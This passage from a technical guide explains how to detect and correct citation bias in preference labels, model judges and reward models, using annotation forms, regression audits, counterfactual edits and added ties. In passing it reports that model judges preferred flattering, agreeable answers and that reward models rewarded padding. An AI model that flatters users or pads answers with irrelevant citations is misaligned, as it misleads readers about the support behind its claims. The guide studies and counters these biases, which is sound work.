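Annotators may not check sources even when told to, and the participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment rarely looked at the citations. The form should therefore record which pages an annotator opened and for how long. Without that record, researchers can't tell whether an annotator rejected a heavily cited answer because its sources were poor or because it looked cluttered.

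If the form requires a click on every link before it proceeds, some annotators will click through them all in a few seconds without reading the pages. Copying the sentence that supports a claim is harder to fake and leaves evidence that a second person can check quickly, but it also partly tests reading ability and will slow everyone down. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per pair lose money whenever they read a source carefully, which is a good reason to pay by the hour, as Nakano and colleagues did.

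A record of when annotators open sources doesn't show how checking affects their labels, because annotators who already doubt an answer may be more likely to open its sources. A developer can measure the effect by making checking compulsory for a random selection of pairs. If annotators choose the answer with more citations in 58% of pairs where checking is optional and 51% where it is compulsory, the difference is an estimate of how much compulsory checking changes their choices. In a collection of 10,000 pairs, making checking compulsory for 1,000 would be enough to detect a difference of that size.

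### One pair on the complete form

The two coffee answers show how such a form can change a label. An annotator who opens everything would fill in the form like this:

| Question on the form | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| How many claims need a source? | 4 | 4 |
| How many of those does a cited page support? | 4 | 4 |
| How many citations does the answer have? | 4 | 9 |
| How many did you open? | 4 | 9 |
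| How many support their claim? | 4 | 4 |
| How many are irrelevant? | 0 | 5 |
| How many contradict their claim? | 0 | 0 |
| Is the text accurate and clear? | Yes | Yes |

The annotator then compares the answers and prefers A by a small margin, because A is better on relevance and the two are equal on support, coverage and content. If the same annotator gave a single overall vote without opening any links, they might well choose B.

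Suppose 55 out of 100 annotators choose B in a single vote, but only 30 do after completing the form. In the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting score gap changes from 0.20 in B's favor to log(70/30), or 0.85, in A's favor. The 30 who still choose B may like having more links even when they know the links are useless, and a form that corrects mistaken beliefs about the sources can't change that preference.

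The purpose of the citations determines whether a narrow win for A is the right label. If annotators are instructed that only support for the claims matters, they should record a tie. Nakano and colleagues kept ties in their training data and treated them as 50% preferences, which pushes the reward model towards giving both answers the same score. A tie on the coffee pair therefore directly trains the reward model to give no credit for five irrelevant links, and a developer who discards ties loses that training signal.

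If B's five extra links led to independent studies that support its claims, the form would show nine supporting citations and no irrelevant ones, and the annotator could reasonably prefer B. If instead one of B's original four citations led to the wrong page, and none of the extra links supported the claim it was cited for, B's coverage would fall to three claims out of four, and the annotator should clearly prefer A. B has nine citations in every version, so an annotator who doesn't open them would probably choose B every time.

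### Running a pilot

A pilot can reveal that annotators interpret the form differently from its designers before many labels have been collected. Nakano and colleagues gave contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. They also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to all their annotators. Later in the project, they dropped an option for flagging bad questions because they felt annotators were overusing it.

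Menick and colleagues admitted only annotators whose preferences matched the researchers' own on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons. This removes careless annotators, but it can also select for people who share the researchers' tastes. If the researchers favoured answers with long reference lists, annotators who didn't would be more likely to fail. Testing candidates on whether particular pages support particular claims is safer, because anyone can verify the answers.

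The pilot should include some pairs like the coffee answers, in which extra citations add nothing. With 200 such pairs, the standard error on the share of votes for the padded answer is about 3.5 percentage points. That many pairs would probably be enough to detect a 60:40 preference for padding but would often miss a 55:45 one, which takes nearly 800 pairs to detect reliably. A developer who can't collect that many can still learn how long a comparison takes, how often annotators open sources, and which questions they disagree about most.

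### Prompting a model judge

A model judge can fill in the same form at a much lower cost per pair. It also needs its own safeguards, starting with one for answer order, because some judges favor whichever answer they read first or last. A developer can show the judge both orders, as Hou and colleagues did, keep the label only if the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. This doubles the number of calls and does nothing about citation bias. Coffee answer B has nine citations in either position, so a judge that rewards citation count would choose it both times and look reliable.

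Telling the judge to ignore a feature seems to have little effect. Hou and colleagues added a sentence to their SciArena prompt telling the judge not to let answer length influence its evaluation, and 97% to 99% of each judge's decisions stayed the same. Three of the four judges had strongly favored longer answers, by 9 to 11 points for each standard deviation of extra length. If length differences are roughly normally distributed, the average gap between two answers is 0.8 standard deviations, and removing the bias would require changing about 7% to 9% of decisions. The instruction changed at most about 3%, so it would have removed less than half of the bias even if every change had reduced it.

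Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more decisions, between 5% and 16%, but agreement with the original prompt doesn't show whether the new decisions were better. Hou and colleagues didn't test an instruction to ignore the number of citations. Such an instruction could fail in the same way, or it could work too well and make the judge also ignore citations that matter.

### Giving the judge the sources

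Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access to the cited documents through external tools, and point to work by Findeis and colleagues (2025) on whether external validation tools improve the quality of a model judge's labels. Search tools that verify facts solve a slightly different problem, because a judge has to read the cited page to tell whether it supports the claim. A judge that searches the web may find a good study confirming that coffee is linked to a lower risk of diabetes, even though the page the answer cites is about bean prices.

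The most direct method is to put the cited pages into the prompt. The coffee pair would need nine pages, because both answers cite four of the same ones. Long pages make this method expensive. Some pages also block automatic copying, so the judge needs an option to mark a citation as uncheckable. Otherwise, answers that cite paywalled journals would lose to answers that cite open blogs. Supplying only short passages is cheaper but brings back the problem of who selects them.

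If a system gives both models the same passages, as SciArena does, its developer already has the relevant text and can pass it to the judge.

### Proof before preference

Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that a judge bases its decision on it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested a protocol that makes the judge write down its evidence first. Five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges worked under three protocols:

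- With the plain prompt, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation.
- With criteria only, the prompt also told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.
- With proof before preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted the text that supported them. It could not change these notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only the notes, and ranked them by their scores.

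Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant cues changed the verdicts. In one test, they labelled each summary as coming from a language model or from older software, and showed the judge swapped labels first and then the correct ones. In others, they padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table gives the range across the five judges.

| Measure | Plain prompt | Criteria only | Proof before preference |
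|---|---|---|---|
| Equal summaries judged a tie | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |
| Shift towards the confident summary | 4–11 points | 8–14 points | 0–2 points |

Proof before preference did best on every measure, by a wide margin. Adding criteria alone made the judges much better at recognizing ties than the plain prompt did, but also more easily swayed by padding, so adding only a rubric is risky. The researchers suggest that a confident tone earned extra credit under criteria such as fluency. A criterion like "appropriate use of citations" could similarly lead a judge that can't read the sources to reward a long reference list.

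Part of the improvement may come from the ties, since a cue can change few preferences when a judge calls nearly everything a tie. This probably doesn't explain the result for labels, because the criteria-only judges also recognized most ties and still changed their verdicts about as often as with the plain prompt. The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs, covers only summaries, and uses small judges, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models or for answers with citations. The protocol also needs several steps for each comparison and produces more ties on close pairs.

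For citations, the judge's notes should quote the cited page as well as the answer. A program can then check that each quote appears on that page, which takes little compute and catches invented evidence. On the coffee pair, the judge would have to find a sentence about diabetes on a page about roasting. If it found none, it would have nothing to quote, and the link would earn no credit. This adaptation seems promising, but Tapwal and colleagues didn't test it.

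### Choosing a judge

Developers often choose a judge by how often it agrees with human labels, but the agreement rate can hide a bias. Suppose experts choose the more heavily cited answer in 50 of 100 pairs, and two judges each agree with them on 80. One judge makes 10 mistakes in favor of the more heavily cited answer and 10 against it, so it also chooses that answer 50 times. The other makes 18 in favor and 2 against, so it chooses that answer 66 times. Only the second judge's labels would teach a reward model to reward citations.

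Hou and colleagues therefore recommend measuring agreement, but also looking at what each judge responds to and deciding which biases are acceptable for the task. A high ranking isn't enough, because in their results the top-ranked judge, Skywork, also penalized citation count most. A developer would have good reason to pick Skywork to avoid length bias, but might regret the choice if they also wanted thorough reference lists.

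Matching human preferences isn't always the right goal for a judge. A judge that perfectly imitated Search Arena's voters would reward irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. It makes more sense to compare judges with annotators who have opened the sources, even if this means a smaller sample.

Combining judges with opposite biases, such as Llama and Skywork, might cancel some of the average effect of extra sources, but the biases could easily fail to cancel on new data. Skywork, for example, showed a strong penalty for citation count on SciArena but no reliable penalty on ResearchQA. A developer would need to test the judges on answers from the system that will produce the training pairs, and repeat the test when that system changes.

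## Measuring citation bias in a dataset and a reward model

A developer should measure how closely the labels follow citations before training on them, because even a good labelling form can't guarantee unbiased labels. A regression on the preference pairs estimates how strongly each citation feature is associated with an answer being preferred. After training, the developer can change only the citations in a set of answers and measure how much the reward model's scores change. Both measurements are worth doing, because a reward model may fail to learn a pattern in its training data or may exaggerate a weak one.

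### From answers to a regression

The audit starts with a program that finds every citation mark in every answer and matches it to a source. The audit then uses these matches to compute citation count, diversity and, if the citations show dates, age. Two web addresses that lead to the same page should count as one source, or the measured diversity will be too high.

For each pair, the program subtracts answer B's value for a feature from answer A's. It then standardizes this difference by subtracting the dataset's mean difference and dividing by the standard deviation. If the mean difference is zero and the standard deviation is four citations, an answer with nine citations has a standardized lead of 1.25 over an answer with four. If the dataset stores winning answers first, the program should randomly choose which answer is A.

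The regression needs controls, or the estimated effect of citations will include the effects of other features. Hou and colleagues control for length in characters and for unique content, which they measure with BERTScore. BERTScore matches the words of one answer to the words closest in meaning in the other. They removed inline citations before this comparison but mention no such step for length. A citation such as "Wei et al. 2023a" adds 16 characters, so a length control that includes citations would absorb part of the effect the audit is meant to measure. Removing citations from both measures is safer.

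The basic regression is then

log odds(A wins) = β₀ + β₁ × diversity + β₂ × count + β₃ × age + β₄ × length + β₅ × content

where each feature is a standardized difference and β₀ captures any habit of picking the first answer.

An example with invented numbers shows why the measurement should account for length. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one answer has more citations and one answer is longer.

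| Answer with more citations | Pairs | Wins for that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Also longer | 800 | 480 (60%) |
| Shorter | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| All | 1,000 | 560 (56%) |

On its own, citation count seems to matter. The answer with more citations wins 56% of the time, which gives a coefficient of log(56/44), or 0.24. But the longer answer wins 60% of the time in both rows. If c is the effect of having more citations and l is the effect of being longer, both in log odds, the two rows give

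c + l = log(60/40) = 0.405

c − l = log(40/60) = −0.405

so c is 0 and l is 0.405. These annotators simply like longer answers, which usually have more citations.

Length doesn't always explain the whole preference for answers with more citations. If the wins had been 512 (64%) and 88 (44%), citation count alone would have a coefficient of 0.41, and controlling for length would lower it to 0.17. Between two answers of equal length, the one with more citations would win 54% of the time.

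Adding a control also makes the estimate less precise, because separating the two effects depends heavily on the 200 pairs in which they act in opposite directions. In the first example, the standard error of the citation coefficient rises from 0.064 to 0.081, so the estimate of zero is compatible with a win rate anywhere from 46% to 54%. The variance inflation factor measures this loss of precision. It equals 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features explain. The factor here is 1.56, and the standard error grows by its square root, 1.25. Hou and colleagues report factors below 2 for all their features, so overlap between features should have widened their intervals by at most about 41%.

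### Fixed and random effects

The basic regression treats all comparisons alike, but some models write better answers than others, and a feature may matter more for some questions. On Search Arena, for example, Miroyan and colleagues found a coefficient for length of 0.156 on factual lookups, compared with 0.334 on the full dataset. Hou and colleagues allow for both kinds of difference with a mixed-effects model:

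log odds(A wins) = Xβ + Zu, where u follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance G

X contains the standardized differences, and β contains the fixed effects, the coefficients that apply to the whole dataset. Z records which groups each comparison belongs to, such as the two answering models, the subject and the type of question. The random effects, u, measure how far each group differs from the overall pattern.

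A random intercept changes the odds for a whole group, regardless of the features. It can account for the wins of a strong model that happens to cite varied sources. A random slope lets the effect of a feature differ between groups, so diversity could add three points on one type of question and nothing on another.

The mixed-effects model pulls each group's estimate towards zero, most strongly for groups with little data. SciArena has 480 pairings of models with about 26 comparisons each, far too few to estimate the effect of citations separately for each pairing. The mixed-effects model estimates how much the effect varies between pairings and uses that variation to calculate the uncertainty of the average effect.

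Hou and colleagues' final model of SciArena's human votes is

log odds(A wins) = β₀
+ (β₁ + model pair + question type) × diversity
+ (β₂ + subject) × count
+ (β₃ + model pair + subject) × age
+ (β₄ + model pair + subject) × length
+ (β₅ + model pair + subject + question type) × content
+ random intercepts

Each group name in brackets stands for that group's adjustment to the coefficient beside it. The random intercepts cover the two models, their pairing, the question type, and some combinations of model with question type or broad field.

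The researchers started with more random effects and removed some using the Akaike information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. They kept all the fixed effects. Using the same votes to choose the random effects and to compute the estimates can make the intervals slightly too narrow. Ranking the models by their intercepts gives nearly the same order as SciArena's leaderboard (a rank correlation of 0.92), so the intercepts do seem to capture how good each model is.

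To convert a coefficient β into a win-rate change, the software works out how much a small lead in the feature would change each comparison's probability p. The change per standard deviation is approximately

β × p × (1 − p)

and the published figure is the average over all comparisons. A coefficient of 0.08 adds 2.0 points to a 50% chance, 1.3 to an 80% chance and 0.7 to a 90% chance. In a dataset with equal numbers of each, the win-rate change would be 1.3 points. The same coefficient therefore gives a smaller win-rate change when more of the contests are one-sided.

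### How many pairs an audit needs

The 95% interval for citation diversity extends about 6.3 points either side of the estimate in ResearchQA, which has 169 pairs, and 1.7 points in SciArena, which has 12,249. An interval's width is normally inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. SciArena has 72 times as many pairs as ResearchQA, so its interval should extend only about 0.75 points either side, but it is 2.3 times as wide as that.

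Random slopes probably explain much of the difference. If the effect of diversity varies between question types, more votes make the estimate for each type more precise, but the average for questions in general remains uncertain because it rests on only six types. A rough calculation that treats the six types as equally common suggests that a standard deviation of two points between types would account for the whole gap. Ten times as many votes would then narrow the interval only from 1.7 to about 1.6 points either side, so collecting new types of question would be more useful. Variation between model pairs matters much less, because there are 480 of them. It would need a standard deviation of about 17 points to explain the gap alone, which seems implausible.

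The intervals for the other features partly fit this explanation. All five features use the same votes, but the interval extends 1.0 points either side of the estimate for citation age and 3.2 for unique content. Unique content is the only feature with slopes for model pair, subject and question type, while citation age has none for question type. Citation count fits less well, because its interval extends 1.8 points either side even though it has a slope only for subject. Random intercepts may also widen some intervals, because accounting for differences between models leaves less variation in citations to learn from.

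The two datasets also differ in ways that make ResearchQA's interval look more precise than it should. Its regression has only a random intercept for field, so it assumes that diversity has the same effect in all eight fields. If that is wrong, 6.3 points is too narrow. All its answers come from the same two models, which removes another source of variation. Its votes also seem easier to predict from the features, which tends to narrow the interval.

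For planning, an auditor can estimate the margin of error as 98 / √N percentage points, where N is the number of pairs. The margin is about 10 points with 100 pairs, 3 with 1,000 and 1 with 10,000. The formula assumes evenly matched answers, features that don't overlap and no random slopes, so real margins will often be wider. Under the same assumptions, an audit needs about 4,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect.

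Small audits also tend to overestimate the effects they detect. With 169 pairs, an estimate for diversity had to exceed about 6.3 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 3 points, every significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice its size.

### Limits of the regression

A regression on votes shows association, not cause, and controls don't fully solve that problem. When Miroyan and colleagues controlled for length, citation count and source type together, the scores of Search Arena's models moved closer together, particularly among Perplexity's top three. Voters could have overrated models with long, heavily cited answers, or the controls could have removed real differences in quality, since the researchers note that factuality and coverage may correlate with citation count. Hou and colleagues point out that a model judge can learn to rely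 on a feature even if it doesn't cause preferences. The same is true of a reward model, so a correlation between citations and preference labels is still a reason to test the reward model for citation bias.

The regression also assumes that each extra citation has the same effect on the log odds. This is doubtful, because Ding and colleagues' trust experiment suggests that going from no citations to one matters more than going from five to six. Hou and colleagues didn't test whether the effect of an extra citation changes as the count rises. They did test whether the effect of diversity depends on answer length, and the interaction was significant in one of ten regressions. If the tests were independent, at least one significant result would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

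An auditor can do so by adding the difference between the squared counts, count(A)² − count(B)². The square of the difference wouldn't work because it is the same whichever answer has more citations, so it can't favor either one. Grouping the counts into ranges, such as 0, 1 to 3, 4 to 8, and 9 or more, also works and gives results that are easier to read.

Coefficients on overlapping features must be interpreted carefully even when the variance inflation factors are low. Adding new sources usually raises both count and diversity, so an auditor has to combine the two coefficients to estimate the effect of adding sources.

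The most serious gap in the basic regression is that it does not measure whether the cited sources support the claims. A developer with the resources to check the sources should replace the total citation count with two features, the number of supporting citations and the number of irrelevant ones. A positive coefficient on irrelevant citations, with supporting citations, length and content held equal, is fairly direct evidence of bias.

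Checking sources can introduce its own bias. Miroyan and colleagues excluded samples with pages they couldn't copy for technical, access or licensing reasons, so their sample may underrepresent answers that cite paywalled journals. Their prompt also limited the label "irrelevant" to pages "completely irrelevant" to the claim and had no label for partial support.

### Searching for features nobody listed

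*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features that no auditor thought to test. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtract one answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network describes each pair with a few active features, on average 4 out of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words. Another language model tests the description on 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature. Finally, a logistic regression that controls for length estimates which features predict the label.

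The features predicted labels fairly well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. On LMArena, a general chat site, answers with headings, lists and bold text won 19 points more often, and refusals won 31 points less often. The LMArena figures compare answers with and without a feature, so they aren't on the same scale as Hou and colleagues' changes per standard deviation.

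The first two steps need no labels, so researchers can use them to check what they can measure with a set of answers before paying annotators. If both answers in every pair cite about the same number of sources, the votes can't show a preference for citation count.

This method would probably catch a preference for answers that look scholarly, but it could easily miss the difference between four citations and nine, which barely changes an answer's meaning. It would also miss whether the cited pages support the answer's claims. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Support is even harder to capture, because the cited pages aren't part of the answer.

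*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches for patterns that a program can check exactly. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as an expression that is true or false for a given text. One pattern might be "contains more than five bracketed numbers". Fisher's exact test then checks whether each pattern occurs with one label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. Patterns that pass must pass again on held-out data.

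The researchers then edited the pattern out of some texts and checked whether a trained model changed its prediction. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, BERT relied on 9 of the 10 patterns they tested, while RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on only 6. This is good evidence that an audit of the data can't replace a test of the model. On RewardBench2, a set of preference data, they ran only the search and the statistical tests, so this part of the study doesn't show what any reward model relies on.

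*UNMASK* could mismeasure citation bias in three ways. It discards associations below a minimum strength, so it could miss citation effects in human votes, most of which are weak. An optional filter removes patterns that occur in nearly all examples with a given label, which could exclude "has at least one citation" in a dataset where most answers have one. The statistical test does not control for length, so it could report a citation pattern that only reflects longer answers.

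Findeis et al. (2025), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, compress a set of preference labels into short written principles, which may expose annotators' biases. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) looks for features inside the reward model, has GPT-4o describe them, and sorts them by whether they rise or fall with human preference. Either method might turn up a principle or feature such as "uses academic references", but an auditor would still have to check whether those references support the claims they are cited for.

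### Testing a reward model with edited answers

The most direct test of a reward model uses counterfactual pairs, here for measurement rather than training. The tester takes several hundred answers with checked citations and makes versions that change only the citations. The table shows these edits for coffee answer A, which has four claims and four supporting citations.

| Edit | Citations | Supported claims | Score change in a sound model |
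|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every citation | 0 | 0 of 4 | Falls |
| Repeat every citation | 8 | 4 of 4 | Doesn't rise |
| Add five irrelevant citations | 9 | 4 of 4 | Doesn't rise |
| Replace every source with an irrelevant one | 4 | 0 of 4 | Falls at least as far as after removal |
| Replace every source with an invented one | 4 | 0 of 4 | Falls at least as far as after removal |
| Reorder and renumber the references | 4 | 4 of 4 | Stays the same |

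Repeating every citation doubles the count but leaves diversity at 2 bits, so it isolates the effect of count. Adding irrelevant citations from five new sources raises both count and diversity, and shows how much the score changes without good reason. The drop in score after removing citations is meaningful only if the question calls for sources, so the tester should leave out requests such as writing a poem. If citations contain names and years, the tester should also add harmless text with the same number of characters to some answers, to check whether length affects the score.

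An answer with irrelevant or invented sources should score no higher than the same answer with no sources, because such sources give readers false confidence. But a reward model that is given only the answer can't reliably distinguish a real source from a plausible invention. If it lowers the score when real citations are removed, it will probably also score an answer with invented citations above one with none. It is therefore unlikely to pass both the removal test and the invention test. A developer can either include the cited pages in the prompt or accept a model that gives citations almost no credit and separately measure how well the sources support the answer.

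The pass rule should depend on how the developer plans to train. If t is the KL coefficient, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, a score gap g multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring version by exp(g / t) at the optimum. Suppose the developer will tolerate padding that becomes at most 1.5 times as likely in odds. The largest acceptable gap is then

d = t × log(1.5)

or about 0.04 when t is 0.1. That corresponds to a preference of only 51 to 49, so a reward model can fail with a bias that few people would notice in its individual scores. A reasonable rule would have these conditions:

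- For repeated and added citations, the upper end of the 95% interval for the average score change is below d.
- For reordered references, the whole interval lies between −d and d.
- For removed, irrelevant and invented sources, the original answer scores higher at least 90% of the time.
- Answers with irrelevant or invented sources score, on average, no more than d above the same answers without citations.

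The 90% figure is a judgment call, and a developer could reasonably choose a stricter one. The first two conditions need a large enough sample. If the score change has a standard deviation of 0.3 across answers, 500 answers give a margin of about 0.026, so a model passes the first condition if padding raises the average score by less than about 0.014. With 100 answers, the margin is 0.059, and even a model with no average bias would usually fail it.

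The developer should apply the rule separately to each type of question. If padding raises the score by 0.5 on half the questions and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, the average change is zero, but training would still teach the model to pad its answers to the first half. The size of the change also matters, so a win percentage like the one in Zhang and colleagues' link test isn't enough.

### What RAG-RewardBench covers

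*RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan et al., 2024) tests reward models on answers with citations, but it can't show whether the models are biased. It contains 1,485 preference pairs in which the prompt includes the retrieved documents, so the reward model can check the sources. One subset concerns citations to particular sentences, including unnecessary and missing ones. Other subsets cover reasoning across several documents and declining to answer when the documents contain too little information.

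For the citation subset, four model judges scored answers from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, and whether the citations were appropriate, correct and specific enough. Jin and colleagues averaged the scores and kept pairs of answers that differed by 1 to 2 points. A graduate-level annotator also labeled 50 pairs from each subset. The correlation with the human labels was 0.78 for citations, which is decent but below the average of 0.84.

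Skywork-Critic 70B, one of Hou and colleagues' judges, had the highest overall accuracy (78.3%) of the 45 models tested. But on citations it scored 68.1%, compared with 76.5% for Self-taught-Evaluator 70B and 50% for guessing. For a developer who cares mainly about citations, the score on that subset is therefore more useful than the overall ranking.

Even the citation score is a poor measure of bias. The two answers in a pair come from ordinary generation and can differ in clarity and accuracy as well as citations, so a reward model could often pick the right one without using the citations. The benchmark also reports a single accuracy for the whole subset, so a model that always favors more citations could get the same score as one that always favors fewer.

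The labels are another weakness, because they come from model judges that may share a bias. They also seem to depend on how the judges are asked. Each label is based on the average of scores from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. When Jin and colleagues asked the same four models to choose between the two answers directly, they agreed with the labels on only 58% to 64% of citation pairs. Some disagreement with an average is normal, but this much suggests that scoring citations separately and choosing an answer overall measure rather different things.

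The benchmark would still be a good starting point for a counterfactual test. Each prompt already contains the documents, so a tester could take the better answer in a pair, change its citations to point to documents that don't support the claims, and see whether the reward model lowers the answer's score.

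## Correcting the pairs and the training objective

Once an audit has found citation bias, a developer can correct the preference pairs or change how the reward model learns from them. Researchers developed most of these corrections for length, formatting, flattery and similar features, so the results apply to citations only by analogy. The analogy is weakest for methods that assume the unwanted feature is unrelated to quality, because citations often improve an answer, unlike features such as emoji, which rarely do.

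### Balancing and filtering the pairs

The simplest correction is to delete some of the pairs that the more heavily cited answer won, until it wins half of the remaining pairs. This can create a bias where there was none. In the invented audit of 1,000 pairs from the previous section, the answer with more citations won 560 times, but only because it was usually longer. Deleting 120 of those wins at random leaves 440 wins and 440 losses. It also multiplies the odds of a win for the more heavily cited answer by 440/560, or 0.79, whatever the lengths of the two answers. Between answers of equal length, where citations had made no difference, the one with more citations now wins only 44% of the time. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to penalize citations.

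A better version uses the coefficient that remains after controlling for length, content and, if possible, the number of supporting citations. In the second invented example, that coefficient was 0.17. Keeping each pair that the more heavily cited answer won with probability e^(−0.17), or 0.84, cancels the citation effect, leaves the effect of length unchanged, and discards just over 90 of the 1,000 pairs.

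Filtering deletes every pair in which an answer has the unwanted feature. This should work if a reward model ignores features it never saw in training, but the model starts from a pretrained language model, which may already associate the feature with good answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that filtering leaves some bias, partly because their filtered reward model still chose the version with bold text 57.5% of the time. In a later run with what appears to be the same filter, the figure was 49.0%. Each figure comes from 200 test pairs and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so it isn't clear that any bias towards bold text remained.

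The drawback of filtering is clearer. Removing 57% of the pairs lowered accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, by 3.7 to 7.6 points in each of its four categories. All 12,249 SciArena pairs that Hou and colleagues analysed have citations in both answers, so the same filter applied to citations would delete them all. A developer could instead keep only pairs with equal citation counts, but those pairs contain no evidence that padding is worthless.

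### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Counterfactual augmentation adds pairs to the preference data instead of deleting information from it. The developer edits an answer to include the unwanted feature, then adds a pair in which the edited version loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested this method on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness.

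The researchers first measured how much reward models' preferences differ from people's. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to amplify the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that neither would stand out just because it had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because the questions were about language-processing research.

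Four reward models trained on the public Skywork preference data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they showed almost no preference about jargon, which people clearly disliked. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. Three prompted model judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed most from people on length and vagueness. In the flattery pairs, these judges chose the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

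The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The researchers conclude that reward models can turn small imbalances in the data into much stronger preferences. That is plausible, but they did not retrain a reward model on balanced data, so the pretrained models could also have contributed to these preferences.

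To correct the reward models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference label. Between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature were enough to change the reward models' choices. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Choosing the amplified version | Disagreeing with people |
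|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench accuracy barely changed, but only jargon and vagueness clearly improved. The reward models had not favored lists or flattery more than people did, so training them to favor these less could only overcorrect, and the small increases in disagreement suggest that it did. Combining the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one training run worked about as well as correcting each separately, and lowered RewardBench accuracy by about 0.9%.

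The result for length may look worse than it is. The published agreement rate among annotators was 71.9%, with a two-to-one vote counting as two-thirds. That implies all three annotators agreed on only about 16% of the pairs. The rest were decided by a two-to-one vote, and even an excellent reward model would often disagree with such a narrow majority. On the other hand, the training and test edits came from the same model and prompts, so the corrected reward models might do less well on jargon from another source.

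Citations were not among the five features, but the method is easy to apply to them because a program can insert citations without changing the wording. The percentages don't carry over. Jargon is visible in the text, but an irrelevant citation looks like a relevant one unless its title shows that it is irrelevant. If the answer with more citations is the rejected one in every added pair, and the reward model has no access to the cited pages, the model can only learn to penalize citations in general.

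The edited answer should also differ from the winner only in its citations. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, the edited answer had lost before the edit, so the reward model could often rank the new pair correctly for other reasons. Training pushes the two scores apart in proportion to 1 − sigmoid(gap), which is 0.50 when the scores are equal but only 0.12 when the winner already leads by two points. A pair that is identical apart from its citations, like the two coffee answers, would therefore usually have a larger effect on the reward model.

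### Adding ties

When two versions deserve the same score, the developer can add them as a tie, which counts as a 50% preference for each. If m is the gap between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

loss = −½ log sigmoid(m) − ½ log sigmoid(−m)

which is lowest when m is zero. Ties can therefore shrink a bias but can't reverse it, whereas pairs in which the padded answer loses can do both.

The drawback is that correcting the bias with ties takes many more pairs. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ only in padding, and the padded answer wins 550 of them. Adding 100 pairs in which it loses brings its share to exactly 50%. Adding 500 brings it down to 37%, which would teach the reward model to score the padded answer 0.55 points lower. With ties alone, it takes 4,000 to bring the share down to 51%, which is about the largest bias the pass rule in the previous section allows.

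*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to manage with fewer pairs. It studies DPO, where the scores come from the language model's own probabilities. Some of the same researchers had earlier traced the bias to two sources. The unwanted feature may predict the winner directly, or it may occur alongside a feature that does. More data of the same kind removes neither source. A tie counteracts both, because its two answers share everything that should matter and each is equally likely to count as the winner.

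Ties differ in how much they change the model. The push from a tie is proportional to ½ tanh(m/2), where m is the gap between the model's scores for the two versions. This value is about 0.05 for a gap of 0.2, 0.38 for a gap of 2, and zero when the scores are equal. Moya and colleagues therefore train once on the original pairs, measure the gap on every candidate tie, and keep the ties with the largest gaps. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, no other rule that uses only these gaps does better on average. Some ties can increase the bias, so a more compute-intensive rule also estimates whether each tie pushes the model in a useful direction.

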